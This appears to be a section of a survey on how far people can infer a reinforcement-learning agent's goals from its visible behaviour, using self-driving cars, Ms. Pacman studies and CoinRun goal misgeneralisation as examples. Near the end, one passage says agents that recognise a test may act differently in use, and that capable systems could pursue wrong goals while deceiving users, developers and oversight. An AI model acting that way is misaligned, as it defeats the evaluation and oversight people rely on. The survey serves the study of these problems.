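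The chart could still help her if it mixed clips from all the cars and gave each car a colour. The colours in each group would show which behaviours are unique to one car and which are shared by all. If the clips were a random sample of each car's driving, the number of clips of each colour in a group would also indicate how often each car behaves that way, which a disagreement summary leaves out. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round, so a buyer comparing five cars would have fewer than 40 clips of each and would probably miss anything that happens in only one clip in a hundred.

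## How far visible choices reveal an agent's goals

A buyer who has narrowed five cars down to two and watched their disagreement clips may feel that she knows what each car is trying to do. That feeling could reflect any of three claims. She may see that the cars differ, because one overtakes the lorry and the other stays behind it. She may infer what each car pursues, such as a short trip or plenty of room. Or she may believe that the car she picks will serve her own goals on her daily commute.

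The studies of Frogger players and of robots in a crowd support only the claim that people can see differences between agents. Participants could pick the better agent by watching which one got further, without knowing what reward either was trained on. That is enough to choose an agent for the situations in the clips. But a self-driving car will meet situations that weren't in the clips, and its buyer can predict its behaviour there only from what she thinks its goals are.

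### Naming the goal from an explanation

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposed a way to test whether people can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers train several agents in one environment on different reward functions, explain one agent's behaviour to a person and ask which goal it has. Most earlier tests asked people to predict an agent's next action, which is of little use for an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. Others asked people how well they understood the explanation, which measures their opinion of it.

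Towers and colleagues then ran the test, called goal identification, with four agents that played Ms. Pacman:

- one earned a point for each dot it ate;
- one earned a point for each energy pill, and for each ghost it ate while the ghosts were blue;
- one earned half a point for every step it stayed alive;
- one lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose that agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the table, a confident answer is one the participant marked "confident" or "very confident".

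| Explanation | Right answers | Share of answers that were confident | Right when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent at a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

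Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. Even the most accurate participant got just nine of the sixteen questions right.

The averages hide large differences between goals. With the reward forecast, people recognised the agent that tried to die 50.5 per cent of the time, even though it was the only one with negative rewards and could be identified by the minus sign alone. They did little better than chance on the other three. With the sentence about the next action, people did well only on the agent that tried to survive (46.5 per cent). Part of that success came from a tendency to guess "survive". People chose it for 36 per cent of all the questions with this explanation, so they would have been right about that often on the surviving agent without reading the explanation.

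The video worked best for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3 per cent) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5 per cent). People who watched the dot-eating agent named pills and ghosts slightly more often than dots. The two strategies overlap, since an agent clearing a maze of dots also runs over the pills.

People were overconfident. They felt confident in over half of all their answers, but only 38 per cent of those answers were right. With the sentence about the next action, people who felt very confident were right only 20.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor predictor of accuracy. They rated the video and the sentence almost equally, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 points, and they rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues see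 the same combination of confidence and poor accuracy in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), where people had to pick the reward sources that mattered most to Pac-Man agents with different priorities.

The best method in the study showed video, which is encouraging for disagreement summaries. But the two best methods also covered the agent's future, while the other two explained a single action, so the longer view may have mattered more than the video. Nobody in the study compared two agents. Showing the dot-eater and the pill-hunter side by side in the same maze might clear up the most common mistake, because they would soon turn different ways, but this is an untested guess.

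In other respects the test was easier than a buyer's task. The researchers designed the goals to produce visibly different play, and the right answer was always on a list, which a buyer doesn't have. A buyer also sees only short clips, from which even a computer can learn little about an agent's goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trained several programs to infer an agent's goal from its path. The best was right 14 per cent of the time after seeing a tenth of the path, 36 per cent after half and 56 per cent after all of it.

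### Many rewards, one policy

Better explanations could raise these figures, but no display of behaviour can fully reveal an agent's goals, because different rewards can produce the same policy. The simplest case is a change of units, such as doubling every reward, which leaves the agent's choices the same.

A less obvious case is potential shaping. Let Φ assign any number to each state, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, everything except the starting value cancels out:

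$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts in the same state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For example, a car could earn 5 points for entering a bus lane and lose 5 for leaving it, with no discounting. If every trip starts and ends outside the lane, the car drives as it would without the rule, but a developer who read the reward function might think the car was attracted to bus lanes.

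Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward function remains unknown after an observer has seen unlimited data of various kinds. Their test for whether the gap matters is practical. Let *f*(*R*) be what an observer can see of an agent with reward *R*, and *g*(*R*) what she wants to know. Her data are sufficient if

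$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. The bus-lane points pass this test when *g* is the car's behaviour on the same roads. Two rewards that match in everything she saw and come apart on the roads she will drive fail it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's trajectories reveal almost nothing about its reward in states it never visits, except that going there would not have earned it more reward overall. For example, if a self-driving car always takes the motorway, its trajectories don't show how it would treat a cyclist in town.

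It can also happen when an action's results change. Suppose overtaking a lorry leads to a close pass 10% of the time on a dry road and 50% of the time on a wet one. Two agents have these invented rewards, and both lose 5 points for staying behind the lorry.

| | Smooth pass | Close pass | Average on a dry road | Average on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −2 | −12 | −3 | −7 |
| Agent B | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

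On dry roads, overtaking loses each agent 3 points on average, so both make the same choice and overtake. Their Q-values would also look identical to an observer who could read them, and so would their reward bars if the agents differed only in the component for room. Once each agent has learned about wet roads, agent A stays behind the lorry and agent B still overtakes. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward inferred from Q-values in one environment could be almost anything wherever actions have different results in a new environment. The proof assumes that rewards depend on how an action turns out, as a penalty for a close pass does.

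*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) quantifies the information lost when different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred possible goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit about its goal, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits.

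Even a buyer who has the goal right can't always predict what the agent will do, because its choices also depend on what it has learned about cause and effect. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical agent that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each one works. Then some patients start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the agent has done and seen so far:

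| | Treatment 1 works | Treatment 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The goal is the same in every row, but an agent with the first model gives the new patients treatment 2 and an agent with the second gives them treatment 1. A hospital that had watched the agent treat ordinary patients for years couldn't tell which treatment it would give the new ones. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's observed behaviour can sometimes rule out some actions in a new situation, and that this is easier when the conditions of that situation were common in training.

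### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agents learned to reach it reliably, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

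This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. It differs from a failure caused by a badly designed reward, because the reward here was correct. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

Suppose a user has to choose between one agent that seeks the coin and another that goes right. On the training levels they run the same way, jump the same obstacles and earn the same 10 points, so an algorithm has no disagreement state to find. Running more episodes helps when revealing situations are rare, but these levels contain none. Two real agents would differ in small ways, so the summary would probably contain a few clips of slightly different jumps, and the user would choose an agent based on its jumping style.

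If the coin is moved to a platform halfway along, a single clip can show the difference, with one agent climbing to the coin and the other running on underneath. But that clip may be left out of the summary, because last-state importance can be zero even when the agents' goals are opposed. Langosco and colleagues also found that the state values learned by PPO, their training algorithm, were high near the end wall and did not discernibly differ between states with and without a coin. A ranking based on such an agent's values would therefore give a missed coin little importance.

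The agent's values did not even match its own behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, away from the place it valued most. So what an agent values can differ from what it pursues, and methods that explain a choice by its Q-values, such as reward decomposition, depend on the two being the same.

Even when the coin is moved, a viewer may not notice that the agent isn't seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its way. A user who watched ten of these levels at random would see about six coins collected and could reasonably conclude that the agent was after coins. To tell whether it is, she needs to see levels where the coin lies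 off the agent's path.

CoinRun also raises a doubt about the goal identification test. Towers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the reward used in training. By that standard, a participant who watched the CoinRun agent and said "it goes right" would be wrong, even though she had understood the agent. The Ms. Pacman agents may not have this problem, since the researchers had watched them play, but anyone who uses the test elsewhere has to check what the agents learned.

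### What later work found about the cause

In CoinRun, goals generalised much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety in training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers had varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

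*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why standard training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. For example, if the true goal is to get the coin and the wrong goal is to reach the end of the level, a level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing. Suppose the total reward on any level ranges from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that is best for the wrong goal then scores at most α below the best possible average. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can stop at such a policy.

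Their remedy is to train against an opponent that picks the levels. The opponent looks for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible result on a level θ and the agent's own result there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so the opponent keeps choosing those levels until the agent learns to go for the coin. The researchers prove that this works if the training is close to ideal. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than standard training but still did so in some cases.

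A developer could use the same search to choose clips for a buyer, but regret has to be measured against a reward, and nobody has written down the buyer's. Searching for levels where two agents behave differently doesn't require a reward. Du and colleagues searched over crowd movements this way, and the same kind of search in CoinRun would soon find that moving the coin separates the two agents. This is an advantage of comparing agents over studying one at a time, but it disappears if both agents go right, because they would then behave the same way wherever the coin was. Two agents from one developer may well share this failure, since it appeared in every CoinRun training run that Langosco and colleagues tried.

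It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually had more influence. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, with either one target or two in sequence. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, many of which were new to it.

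The agents chose between objects mostly consistently, although their training had not specified how to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. A few dozen numbers can therefore summarise about 27,600 test runs per agent, which would take far too long to watch. A buyer could compare two agents by their scores, at least in a world as simple as these mazes.

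The choices also depended on earlier training. After training on a second target, agents still valued features of the first, and swapping the order of the two could change the result considerably. So two agents with the same latest training can pursue different things in unfamiliar states, and an updated car may keep some of the priorities the update was meant to replace.

### Watching agents in unfamiliar states

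The natural reply to the coin problem is to move the coin, taking the agents out of their usual situations to see what they do. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tried this with people in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a world of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. The method paused the agent partway through a run, let a second program steer it somewhere new, and then recorded what the agent did from there. Steering the agent, rather than placing it there directly, ensures that it could actually reach that state.

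Participants watched ten videos and answered ten questions about how the agent would behave when it started in a different room. In one task, they saw the start of a run and picked the agent's actual continuation from three options. In the other, they predicted whether the agent would succeed.

| Videos shown | Picked the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
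| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Runs with states that the agent treated as critical | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Runs from unfamiliar states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Unfamiliar states gave significantly better results on the first task, but guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The differences on the second task were not significant. The groups were small, with 10 people each for the first task and 17 to 21 for the second.

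The first column shows that people who saw only ordinary runs did much worse than if they had guessed at random. The agent nearly always succeeded in the room where it was trained and usually failed in the test room, and one of the wrong continuations always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. A buyer who has watched ten smooth motorway trips is likely to assume that trips in town will go smoothly too.

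Viewers who saw the agent fail did not make that error, but they gained little understanding, even though they had watched the agent in the room they were asked about. Their accuracy on the second task is also less impressive than it looks, because each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any group was.

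One small study of online workers isn't conclusive, and it didn't show them two agents side by side. Watching a second agent succeed in the unfamiliar room would at least show that a better result was possible. But *ACTER* (2024) also had a disappointing result. It showed 60 laypeople how different earlier actions would have prevented an agent's failure, and this didn't help them diagnose and correct failures.

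Choosing good unfamiliar states is a separate problem. Frost and colleagues used a hand-written program that could reach every part of a tiny world, but no such program exists for a city. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short set of questions that checks whether an agent shares a person's values. They proved that under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to check an agent across infinitely many environments. The proof is for idealised agents, and a short test also has to be built around the values it checks, so it helps most when the user's goal is already known.

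In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a robot choose the behaviours that would best help a person work out its objective. They accounted for people's inexact inferences, but still found that researchers need better models of how people extrapolate from examples.

Another option is to read an agent's policy instead of watching its behaviour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a small decision tree, in a world where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. Before any test, the tree showed that the agent had learned a fixed route and not the general task. The agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava, which by the definition of Langosco and colleagues looks more like a loss of skill than a wrong goal. The policies of most agents are neural networks, which nobody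 can read in this way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing goals from an agent's internal workings has technical and conceptual problems, as does attributing them from behaviour.

An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently during the test than in actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that more capable systems could pursue the wrong goals while systematically deceiving users, developers and oversight mechanisms.

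### Goals that users bring themselves

Seeing how agents differ and inferring their goals matter to a buyer only if they help her choose a car that suits her. No published study appears to have let people choose between trained agents by their own priorities and then checked how well the chosen agent served them in use. Most studies either assigned the goal, as Solomon and colleagues did with points for coloured balls, or scored people's answers against the reward used in training, as in the Highway study.

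Studies of how agents learn from people's preferences don't show how far visible choices reveal an agent's goals either. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ten experts trained robots by choosing the behaviour they preferred, but the researchers judged the results by a "true reward" fixed in advance. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot movements in environments designed to make their choices informative, and the researchers measured how well the rewards inferred from those choices matched a ground-truth reward.

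Researchers have good reason to assign participants a goal, because they then know the right answer and can count mistakes. But an assigned goal removes the hardest parts of a real choice. A participant who has read that she loses 3 points for touching lava doesn't have to work out how much she minds lava. A car buyer, by contrast, has to decide how many extra minutes of travel she would accept to avoid a close pass, perhaps for the first time, while she watches the clips. She may decide differently after a month of driving with a child in the back. Participants who play on the same kind of board they saw in the demonstration also never find out what the agent does elsewhere.

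*Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) comes closest to using people's own goals. In an online study, a simulated robot prepared to feed people several meals. For each meal it chose where to hold the plate, which dip to use, what signal to wait for and whether to talk. Participants gave feedback based on their own tastes. After the first meal, they significantly preferred the personalised choices to those of a robot that did not adapt, and the robot's predictions of what they would want kept improving. These are real preferences, but the robot was adapting to one person, so nobody had to choose between two finished agents. Participants also rated the choices on a screen, without eating the meals.

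A study could test whether disagreement clips help people find an agent that fits their goals. Each participant would watch clips of two driving agents and choose the one she prefers. The researchers would then give half the participants the agent they chose and the other half the one they rejected, without telling anyone which they had. Everyone would drive with their assigned agent in a simulator for several weeks, on routes that the clips did not cover. If the clips help, participants with their chosen agent should take the wheel less often and be less willing to swap agents. A second group that chose from average scores alone would show whether the clips added anything. The researchers would not need a reward function for the participants, because they would judge fit by how often participants took the wheel and how willing they were to swap.
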